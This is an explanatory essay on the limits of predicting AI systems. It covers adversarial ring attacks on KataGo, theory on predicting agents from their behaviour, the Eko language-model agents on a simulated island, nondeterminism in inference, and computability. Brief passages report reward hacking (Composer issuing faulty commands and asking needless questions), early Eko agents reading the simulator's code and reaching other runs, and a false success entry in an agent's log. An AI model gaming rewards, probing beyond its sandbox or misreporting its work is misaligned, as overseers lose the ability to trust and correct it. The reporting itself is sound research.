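In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. One such rule is that a hole is not a real eye if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two holes that fail this test can still keep the group alive. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has had few examples to learn the exceptions from. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this kind of mistake.

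Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a ring with those on an almost identical position in which a single stone broke the ring. A few channels in one late layer differed sharply, which gives some idea of where the fault lies. But they knew to compare these positions only because the adversary had already found positions that KataGo misjudged.

The method is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

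A person can use the short description "it fails to defend large rings" to predict KataGo's play and beat it. The published weights had determined this behaviour all along, and anyone could have tested it by setting up a ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and some programmers had noticed that Go networks misjudged looped groups. But as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had turned this into a way of winning.

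A record of wins can easily hide a fault of this kind. Two programs could be identical except that one judges rings correctly and the other always loses when a dangerous ring appears. If such a ring appears in one ordinary game in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none will appear in 10,000 games. The two programs would then have the same record, but the second would lose almost every game to an opponent who knew how to make rings.

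### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This worked well against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games to a new network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the newer networks, adding about half as much training as it had already had, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

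In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing programme of retraining, which now included more kinds of ring. For the second, the team trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they used a different type of network.

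KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from nearby points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network in which every point can use information directly from every other point. The program won two of three games against professionals.

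All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | Attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
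| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The retraining made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the table won 4% when its opponent used 4,096 visits.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones where KataGo would then need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

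The transformer result is evidence that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself may seldom face an opponent that tests its bad habits.

A different network design may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, their measure of attack probability fell from 70.4% for a purely convolutional network to 23.9% for the mixed one. But they used existing games and did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues found that new attacks are much harder to defend against than a fixed one, which is easy to counter.

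Each repair also changed the program, so earlier descriptions of its weaknesses went out of date. KataGo lost to the original adversary in 2022 but no longer did a few months later. It could still lose large rings, but the attack now needed a ring of a different shape. Tseng and colleagues report that the ring attacks look similar to a person and are about equally hard to defend against. But networks that learned to handle one kind of ring did not reliably handle another.

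Another proposed defence is a program that keeps updating itself while attackers are learning to beat it. This might work, but the owners' tests would go out of date as quickly as the attackers' methods.

### KataGo in 2026

The name "KataGo" covers a long series of programs. The project's training page lists 958 networks since November 2020, trained with more than 106 million games. In August 2026 the project began uploading stronger networks that use a transformer design. The attacks described above were all tested against older networks, so their win rates do not apply to the new ones. However, the result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume that switching to transformers has removed the weakness.

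In the same interview, which Go Magic adapted from the All Things Go podcast, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. Groups can interact in so many ways that any set of training examples will probably miss some combinations. A person can often grasp the idea after seeing a few examples.

KataGo can still fairly be called superhuman in ordinary games against people. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had said humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game. In the first game, Shin did not expect KataGo's second move and thought it slightly bad, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. The Korea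 Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won the other two games but was not confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with the head start.

### What a record of behaviour can rule out

KataGo's users could have tested it on rings of stones. Sometimes an observer cannot run such a test and must predict what a system will do in one environment from a record of what it did in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a perfect record may not be enough to make that prediction.

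Two definitions of predictability apply to an agent that behaves as if it had an internal model of what causes what, and that chooses the option with the best expected result according to that model. Several models may fit the same record. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one option because it would not be best under any model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every option but one. If there are only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

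Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome under A, then under B.

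| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcomes without the second drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who do well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Without the second drug, both models give identical outcomes, and an AI with either would choose B. With the drug, an AI with the first model would still choose B, but one with the second would switch to A. The observer does not know which model the AI has, so they cannot rule out either treatment.

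The models give the same answer for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ on the other three types because the record has no cases of those patients with a blood pressure of 1. More data of the same kind would not help, since the observer is already assumed to know every frequency exactly.

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Both do well under B but only type 4 does well under A, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole population. The other 60% of patients might all do well only under A, or all do well only under B, so B's total advantage with the drug could be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = +80 points. Without the record, the observer's range would have been −100 to +100. The record narrows it, but the AI could still prefer either treatment.

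In this example, the general condition for ruling out A is

P(Y = 1, Z = 1 under B) − P(Y = 1, Z = 1 under A) > 1 − P(Z = 1)

where Y is the outcome and Z is the blood pressure in the original environment. The left side is B's recorded advantage among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and the right side is the share of patients about whom the record is silent. Here the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition fails. If 90% of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, and B's advantage among them had been worth 40 points in the whole population, the observer could have ruled out A, because 0.4 is more than 0.1.

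If the AI learns that something will affect blood pressure but nobody specifies how, prediction becomes impossible. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can then rule out any option.

### The assumptions, and KataGo

The proofs assume that a causal model can represent the agent's decision-making, that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and that the observer can see the utility it is maximising. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the original environment. The record must cover every option, including those the agent would normally avoid.

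Relaxing most of these assumptions tends to make prediction harder. In one example, Bellot and colleagues estimate that if the medical AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the true frequencies, B's advantage could lie anywhere between −55 and +88 points, rather than between −40 and +80. If the AI is pursuing some other goal, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the recorded outcomes, the observer again can't rule anything out from the record. But records from several environments, or some knowledge of which variables affect which, can narrow the range.

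A program that handles rings and one that does not can have the same record in ordinary games, just as the two medical models give the same predictions for every patient until the second drug is introduced. The theorem does not apply directly to KataGo's defeat, however, because the rules of Go had not changed and KataGo, whose estimates for rings were wrong, was not grounded in those positions.

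The theorem also doesn't refute the second premise of the predictability objection, since it is about predicting an agent from its past behaviour rather than from its program. Someone with KataGo's code and weights can run it to find out what it will do in any given position, and the adversary's search relied on a version of this. But they still have to choose which of Go's roughly 10^172 positions to try.

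## Eko: a language-model agent that learns by writing notes

KataGo's developers had to train new networks to improve its judgement of rings. Some newer programs can learn without any change to their weights. They are built around a language model, a neural network that produces text one short piece at a time, and they store what they learn in text files that they write and later reread. Anyone can see what such a program has learned by reading its files, which are in English.

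In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what a program of this kind does when nobody gives it a task. They put thirteen copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The copies started out identical and ended with different skills, habits and mistakes.

### Thirty hours on an island

Eko is the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a body in the simulation. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives the position, size and colour of every object as text. It can send six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The rock produces new cubes when it hits something with enough force, a rule the designers hid for the agents to find.

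Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever the assistant stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on doing whatever it wanted. A file of instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored, though five other agents without this file took up a similar range of activities. Every hour, the researchers' software reset the island and started a new session, because agents that ran for several hours without a break tended to fall idle. Only Eko's folder of files carried over, so the model had none of the text from the previous session.

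Eko's memory consisted of two files. One was a log of events. Eko could add entries to it but had instructions never to change existing ones. The other file held knowledge and techniques. Eko had instructions to mark each piece of knowledge as verified or as a hypothesis, and to rewrite anything that turned out to be false. At the start of each session, the model received the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of every event in the log.

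The agents also wrote scripts, which are small programs that send commands to the island. Agent 12 wrote one that lays out cubes in the shape of a Christmas tree. The script steers the body around cubes already in place and tries again when it fails to pick up a cube.

### Thirteen histories

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in the second hour and the latest in the thirtieth. Three did this by stacking cubes against it and five by using the rock as a step. Four agents built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 invented versions of basketball and bowling, then spent much of its second fifteen hours laying out stars, a sundial and constellations.

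Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. The other twelve recorded that they could reach one by jumping and moving at the same time. Agent 12 wrote that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres and was "useless for climbing real obstacles", marked this as verified, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. Perhaps it measured its height at the wrong moment, since a jump on the island passes its peak within about a third of a second. It made a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat, in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions.

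MENACE would have recovered from a mistake like this if it had kept trying the move, because each win adds beads. Agent 12's note discouraged it from making the attempts that could have shown the note was wrong.

### What the notes contributed

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful by giving them four tasks, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents with the same model and empty memory files.

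| Task | Agents with thirty hours of notes | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | similar overall; every agent beat 4 cubes |

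Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so an agent that builds more must have found out how to make cubes with the rock. If the notes had made no difference, a gap at least as large as eight agents to two would have arisen by chance about one time in fifty.

Since the weights were the same in both groups, the difference had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting every mention of one technique or belief from the files of three agents. They then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task.

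Deleting the rock technique from agent 2's files reduced the number of towers it built from six to two on average, and its other scores did not change. Agent 7 had wrongly written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this note significantly raised the height of its towers. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire, but it put more objects there in the task that allowed climbing. It seems to have gone back to placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

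These results clearly show that the notes affect the behaviour of the three agents. A probe of a chess network cannot by itself show that the information it finds affects the network's play. But the researchers chose the three cases, so the results do not show how much of a typical agent's file affects what it does.

### A technique the designers had missed

The designers had not planned throwing in mid-jump as a technique. In its sixth hour, agent 1 threw a cube straight up during a jump, expecting it to reach about 26 units, but it reached 32.24. Agent 1 suggested that the cube had picked up some of the body's upward speed, and predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high as one made standing still. The falling throw peaked at 16.27 units and the standing throw at 19.55.

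The island's code confirms this explanation. It sets the velocity of a thrown object to

launch velocity = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b

where s is the requested speed, up to 10, d is the direction of the throw, u is the upward direction and b is the velocity of the thrower's body. A cube thrown straight up at full speed therefore leaves a standing agent at 10 + 6 = 16 units a second. If the body is rising at 20 units a second, the cube leaves at 23, and if the body is falling at that speed, it leaves at 9.

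Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. They had asked another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, to write the island's code from a general description, and Codex had added the last term without being asked. Samuel held that a machine puts out only what has been put into it. In this case, the effect had been put in by a program. The researchers learned of it from the agents, even though they had the complete code all along, as KataGo's users had its weights.

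### What a description has to include

A complete description of Eko needs more than its notes.

| Part | Does it change during a run? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | No |
| The instructions, the list of commands and the software that starts each session | No |
| The text of the current session | Constantly, and it disappears every hour |
| The notes and scripts | Whenever the agent edits them |
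| The island | Constantly, but it returns to its starting state every hour |

Cloos and colleagues could read everything in this table except the weights, because they used the model through Anthropic's online service.

In the coin program's notation, Eko's notes and scripts are part of the state. Both rules depend on the weights, because the same network chooses the next action and decides what to write down. MENACE's update rule fits into a few lines of its operator's manual. Eko's instructions, by contrast, describe only the sort of thing to record, and we would have to run the model to know what it will record after a particular failure.

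The scripts complicate this a little, because when agent 12 runs its Christmas-tree script, the model makes one decision and the script then makes dozens. Agent 12 has in effect added to its own program, as Turing imagined in 1947 that a machine might.

We also need to know how much of the computer the agent can reach. In early tests, the researchers had not yet sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer. Some agents read the island's source code, and some came across other runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. A description that covered only the island would have been wrong about all of these agents.

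### Do the notes say what Eko will do?

A note that is wrong about the island can still help a reader predict what the agent will do. Agent 12's remark about jumping is false, but anyone who read it could have predicted that agent 12 would stay on the ground, both during its thirty hours and in the later tests.

Other notes are unreliable. Agent 10 recorded in its log that it had juggled two cubes for ten cycles without a mistake. When it tried fifty cycles, its script reported complete success in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and down, so agent 10 worked out that the script had been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It corrected the method, managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds, and rewrote its knowledge file. The log still contains the false entry, along with a later one that withdraws it. Someone who read only the first entry would think agent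 10 could do something it had not yet done.

Even when a note is accurate, a reader may not be able to tell from it how it affects the agent. A reader of agent 1's description of the mid-jump throw could not tell that the technique made the agent worse at getting objects onto the Spire when climbing was allowed. Cloos and colleagues found this out by deleting the description and running the agent again.

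The notes also leave out much of Eko's ability, which comes from the weights. New agents with empty files can already build towers and write scripts, and one discovered the rock technique during its hour of testing and built at least five towers. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 started from the same files as the Claude agents but took up a much narrower range of activities. The same notes could therefore lead to different behaviour in a different model.

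The notes seem most useful for rough forecasts. Agent 12 used to review the figures it had already made and then choose a different one. From its log, we could predict that the next figure would be new, and so not an anchor, but we could not predict that it would be a sailboat.

### Replaying and rerunning

Cloos and colleagues can redisplay any moment of an agent's thirty hours. Their software saved the complete state of the island at regular intervals, along with every change in between. To show a moment, it loads the nearest earlier save and applies the changes up to that moment. The result is the same every time, but the language model isn't run again. This is closer to playing a film than to replaying the coin program, which means running the program again.

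Making Eko repeat the same thirty hours exactly is much harder. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain what this would require. A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In their example, a customer-service agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of passing the case to a person, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of refusing the request. Two runs of this agent would take different first steps about 53% of the time. When they do, each run continues from different text, and the differences can grow.

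Random choices can still be repeated exactly, because the random numbers usually come from a stored starting value, as they could in a computer version of MENACE. If two copies of a model have the same weights, text and starting value, and do exactly the same arithmetic, they choose the same first token. Their texts still match, so they choose the same second token, and so on. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that does this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model.

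Repeating an agent's run also requires the same surroundings, and on the island that includes the same timing. When agent 1 threw a cube 0.1 seconds after starting a jump, it reached a height of 43.95 units. When it threw the cube after 0.2 seconds, it reached only 30.19. A short delay in delivering a command could therefore change the course of a second run even if the model produced the same words.

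### Different answers with the randomness turned off

Most models can also run without random choice, by always taking the token with the highest score. Even then, in practice, the same input often gives different outputs on different runs.

The cause begins with rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it rounds every result to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The differences in a language model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher.

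Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can change from one request to the next. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same batch again, but each user controls only one of the requests, so to them the answer appears to vary for no reason.

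The company sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, their best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

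Changing the batch size does not always change a model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which the answer changed at the 58th token when the request shared a batch with seven identical ones, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Hardware can also affect the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With random choice turned off, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition still varied across these combinations, with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost vanished when the computer kept more digits in its calculations.

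So these models have a complete conditional description, but the conditions include the other users' requests and the machine that does the arithmetic. Someone with the weights and the full prompt may still be missing part of the input. This results from how companies choose to run the models, and they could change it if they accepted slower answers.

### Which thing is the agent?

The thirteen Eko agents shared one set of weights, and their bodies and conversations started over every hour. Agent 12 was a different agent from agent 9 because of its folder of text.

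Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity that we take for granted in other agents. They set out four conditions: an observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent during a session, it must remain the same agent from one session to another, and its actions must not contradict its description. They think language-model agents struggle to meet these conditions because the model keeps no record between calls, its outputs vary, and small changes of wording can alter them greatly. Giving the model earlier text helps, but in their view any persistence then depends on how someone selects and arranges that text.

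The variation in outputs seems the weakest part of this argument. MENACE opens differently from one game to the next, but we still know which matchboxes are playing. The model does lack a record, but Cloos and colleagues use "agent" to mean the whole system, including its files. That system kept particular skills and errors for thirty hours, and Eko itself did most of the selecting and arranging.

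Copying is harder to deal with. To test the effect of deleting the rock technique, the researchers started forty separate one-hour runs from agent 2's files, with the technique deleted in half of them. Every run inherited agent 2's past, and none had any record of the others. We could call them forty agents or forty episodes in the life of one, and we can't tell from the files which is right. Perrier and Bennett are right that this would matter if we wanted to hold agent 2 to a promise. It matters less for describing agent 2, because we can describe the state of each run separately.

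We also partly choose where to draw the boundary around a single run, as we do the level of abstraction at which we observe it. We could count agent 12's scripts as part of the agent or as tools. Hydari and Iqbal's formal model includes even the clock, the databases and the user's replies in the agent's state. Any of these choices can give correct predictions, as long as we count whatever we leave out of the agent among its inputs. Predictions can go wrong when something is left out of both, as the other users' requests were.

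### Models whose weights change with use

Eko's weights stayed fixed, as is still normal for language models in late 2026. A company trains a model, releases it, and replaces it some months later. The model stores what it learns from a conversation in the text of that conversation or in files, as Eko did on the island.

The coding company Cursor has been an exception. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor retrained the model based on whether people accepted or rejected its suggestions, and released new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took between 1.5 and 2 hours. Cursor later did something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and released a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev.

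This training sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing faulty commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed one such problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Each version still had fixed weights while in use, so a description of Composer could be accurate, but only for a few hours.

Other methods are still at the research stage. In October 2026, Google published *The sleep framework*, in which a model alternates between use and an offline phase that moves what it has recently learned into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model also trains on examples it generates during this phase, and that people still set the rules for the training. Google has not announced the method as part of a product.

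A model can also edit its weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights, some graded mathematics answers and a place to run code, but not to the usual training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

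If methods like these come into general use, a model's experience will leave fewer traces that people can read. Cloos and colleagues could remove a false belief from agent 7 by searching its files for every mention of the belief. If the belief had been in the weights, they would first have had to find it with the kind of experiments researchers have needed to explain even parts of a chess network.

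## Does interaction make a complete description impossible in principle?

A description of Eko has to allow for the island, just as a description of any game player has to allow for its opponent. A conditional description does this by specifying what the program will do for every possible input. But several theorists have argued that interaction raises a deeper obstacle that would remain even for someone who had all of a program's code and its full state. They variously cite the endless variety of possible inputs, questions that no computer can answer, calculations that nobody can shorten, and opponents who react to being predicted. None of these rules out a complete conditional description, but they limit forecasts and so bear on the predictability objection.

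### Inputs that nobody can list

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the best-known case in the 1990s that interaction makes a complete description impossible. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, starts with its whole input on a tape and receives nothing more until it finishes. An airline's booking system receives new input as it runs, and what customers type next may depend on what the system has just shown them. Wegner (1995), in *Tutorial Notes*, called such systems interaction machines and held that their complete behaviour is "inherently unspecifiable". He compared this with Kurt Gödel's proof that no workable set of axioms captures every truth about whole numbers. In his view, engineers would have to use partial descriptions, such as one of the booking system as passengers use it and another as travel agents use it.

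His reason was that a stream of input with no fixed end is an infinite sequence, and no numbered list can include every infinite sequence. Even the finite histories soon become too many to write down. If a program can receive any of k inputs at each step, there are k^T possible histories after T steps. With ten possible inputs and 100 steps, there are 10^100 histories.

Yet a short description can cover them all. The coin program's code, for example, covers every possible history of the coin, including endless ones, because each guess depends only on the rounds so far. Similarly, the equation y = 2x describes a line completely, although nobody can list all its points.

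Wegner's point about lists does show that most *conceivable* ways of behaving have no short description. A way of behaving assigns an output to every history of inputs. With ten possible inputs, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 histories in the first three steps, so with ten possible outputs there are 10^1,110 ways to behave over those steps. Most follow no pattern and can only be described by writing out nearly the whole table of outputs. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give the general result in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that fewer than one in 2^p strings of binary digits can be shortened by more than p digits, which for p = 10 is fewer than one in a thousand. But a program's behaviour always has a finite description, because the program itself is one.

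Wegner considered a machine that immediately outputs whatever it receives, and argued that its behaviour is richer than any Turing machine's because it can pass on anything the world supplies. A person who knows no chess can do the same against two masters at once, by copying each master's moves onto the other's board, and is certain to score one point out of two. "Repeat what you receive" completely describes the machine, but it is useless for predicting the next move in the chess games, which depends on the masters.

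Wegner's critics mostly thought he had proved less than he claimed. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students who had assessed his argument, he neither formally defined an interactive system nor proved that such systems can do more than algorithms. *Feedback on Wegner Paper* also points out that whether a system is interactive depends on where we draw its boundary. When Samuel's Alpha played Beta, for example, we can describe the two together as a closed computation or Alpha alone as an interaction machine with Beta as its environment, but what happened inside the computer was the same either way.

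Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, compared Wegner's idea of computability with the classical one and concluded that interaction does not refute Church's thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, likened Wegner's complaint to objecting that Turing machines cannot toast bread. A Turing machine connected to a toaster can handle the toaster's internal logic, and one connected to a keyboard can handle a conversation. Wegner still has defenders. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* (2024) counts interaction among the things that make a process more expressive than a Turing machine, but accepts that no programming language can compute a function that Turing machines cannot.

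Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, replied with a procedure that engineers already use for testing. If every keystroke is recorded while someone teaches a learning program, and the recording is fed to an identical computer that starts with the same program, the second computer will pass through the same states and produce the same outputs. So interaction does not prevent replay, but the recording only works for a machine that responds exactly as the first one did. A machine that responded differently would need different inputs, just as a driver who steered differently would need to see a different stretch of road from the one in a video of the first drive.

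The recording also has to exist before anyone can use it, so Wegner was right that nobody can forecast what an interactive program will do from the program alone. His advice about partial descriptions is also sensible if the aim is an explanation that people can use.

### Programs that outgrow a fixed list

In *Beyond Turing Machines*, Ammon (2009) tried to supply the proof that Wegner's argument lacked. Ammon claimed that no machine specified in advance can model systems that change their own finite descriptions by interacting with their environment.

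The proof concerns computable functions, which are rules a program can follow to turn any whole number into a whole number. Suppose a machine generates a list of such functions, f1, f2, f3 and so on. We can define a function g whose value at n is one more than the value of the nth function at n.

| Function | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1(n) = n | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| f2(n) = n² | 1 | 4 | 9 |
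| f3(n) = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| g(n) = fn(n) + 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The function g differs from f1 at 1, from f2 at 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. But g is computable, because a program can look up the nth function, apply it to n and add 1. Therefore, no machine can list all the computable functions.

Ammon then imagined a system that can apply this trick to any list-making machine, constructing a function that is not on the machine's list. Ammon inferred that no predefined machine captures what the system can do.

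The theorem is correct, but the inference depends on confusing the system's rule with its state. As Ammon acknowledged, a Turing machine can construct g. The rule "take the machine you are given, and add 1 to the nth value of its nth function" is fixed and covers every machine the system might meet. The system's stock of functions grows with each encounter, as Eko's stock of scripts grew on the island, and nobody can write down the final stock in advance. But a description of the system doesn't have to include that stock, just as a description of the coin program doesn't have to list every place the coin will ever be.

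Ammon also suggested that such systems can find values of functions that no Turing machine can compute. This is easy if the environment supplies the values. Wegner's repeating machine would print the answers to an unsolvable problem if it were given a correct list of them, but it would do so without computing them.

This defence of conditional description has a limit, because such a description can be complete but uninformative. If we treat every change from outside as an input, including the developers' edits, then "run whatever code the developers install" completely describes the whole series of programs called KataGo since 2019, but it contains no information about Go. Ammon applied the theorem to the internet, to which anyone can add a new program. There the conclusion seems broadly fair, because a fixed rule for the internet exists only if it leaves almost everything to be determined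 by the inputs.

### Questions that no general method can answer

Someone with a program's code, state and future inputs may still want to know whether it will *ever* do a certain thing. One such question, known as the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In 1936 Turing proved that no general method can answer this question for every program and input.

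Suppose that a program H could always do this correctly. We could then write another program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

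The halting problem can also arise for game-playing programs. For any program X, we can build a noughts-and-crosses player that runs one more step of X before each game. The player opens in the centre while X is still running and in a corner once X has stopped, so it will eventually open in a corner if and only if X stops. A method that could determine whether any given player would ever open in a corner would therefore solve the halting problem.

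The title of *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which cites Rice's paper, states a conclusion of the sort people often hope to draw from such results. By itself, Rice's theorem supports the weaker conclusion that no single method can check every program. We can still prove things about particular programs. For example, we can prove that MENACE, whatever its history, can never return to a move whose beads have run out, because the operator adds beads of a colour only after drawing one.

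Another reason the theorems don't apply to MENACE is that they concern machines with unlimited memory, and matchboxes have a limited size. A machine with N possible states that follows fixed rules, with no new input, must return to an earlier state within N steps. It then repeats itself for ever, so we can find out whether it will ever stop by watching it for N steps. If it receives inputs, we can draw a map with an arrow from each state for each possible input, and check whether any route leads to the state that concerns us. In principle, then, a computer can answer every question about whether such a machine could ever do something.

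In practice the map may be far too large to search. If each of MENACE's 1,182 bead counts could be anything from 0 to 99, the machine would have 10^2,364 possible states. A search of a finite machine must eventually end, but it could take billions of years.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, showed that undecidability can arise from learning itself. They studied the replicator dynamic, in which a player shifts towards strategies that are doing better than average. If x_i is the probability of strategy i, the rule is

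rate of change of x_i = x_i × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff)

They proved that there is a table of payoffs for which this simple rule can imitate any Turing machine, with the probabilities serving as the tape. So no general method can determine whether a player learning this way will ever reach a given set of strategies, or even get close to an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing strategy.

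The proof needs probabilities that change smoothly and have unlimited precision, so that a single number can hold any amount of information. No physical device stores such numbers. Cockshott and Michaelson calculated that a one-kilogram slider on a one-metre scale could hold a number to about 70 binary digits before quantum effects blurred it, and that each extra digit would require four times the mass. Andrade and colleagues studied a related learning rule that moves in separate steps, as a computer does. They proved only that it can imitate Turing machines with a limited tape, and left the unlimited case open.

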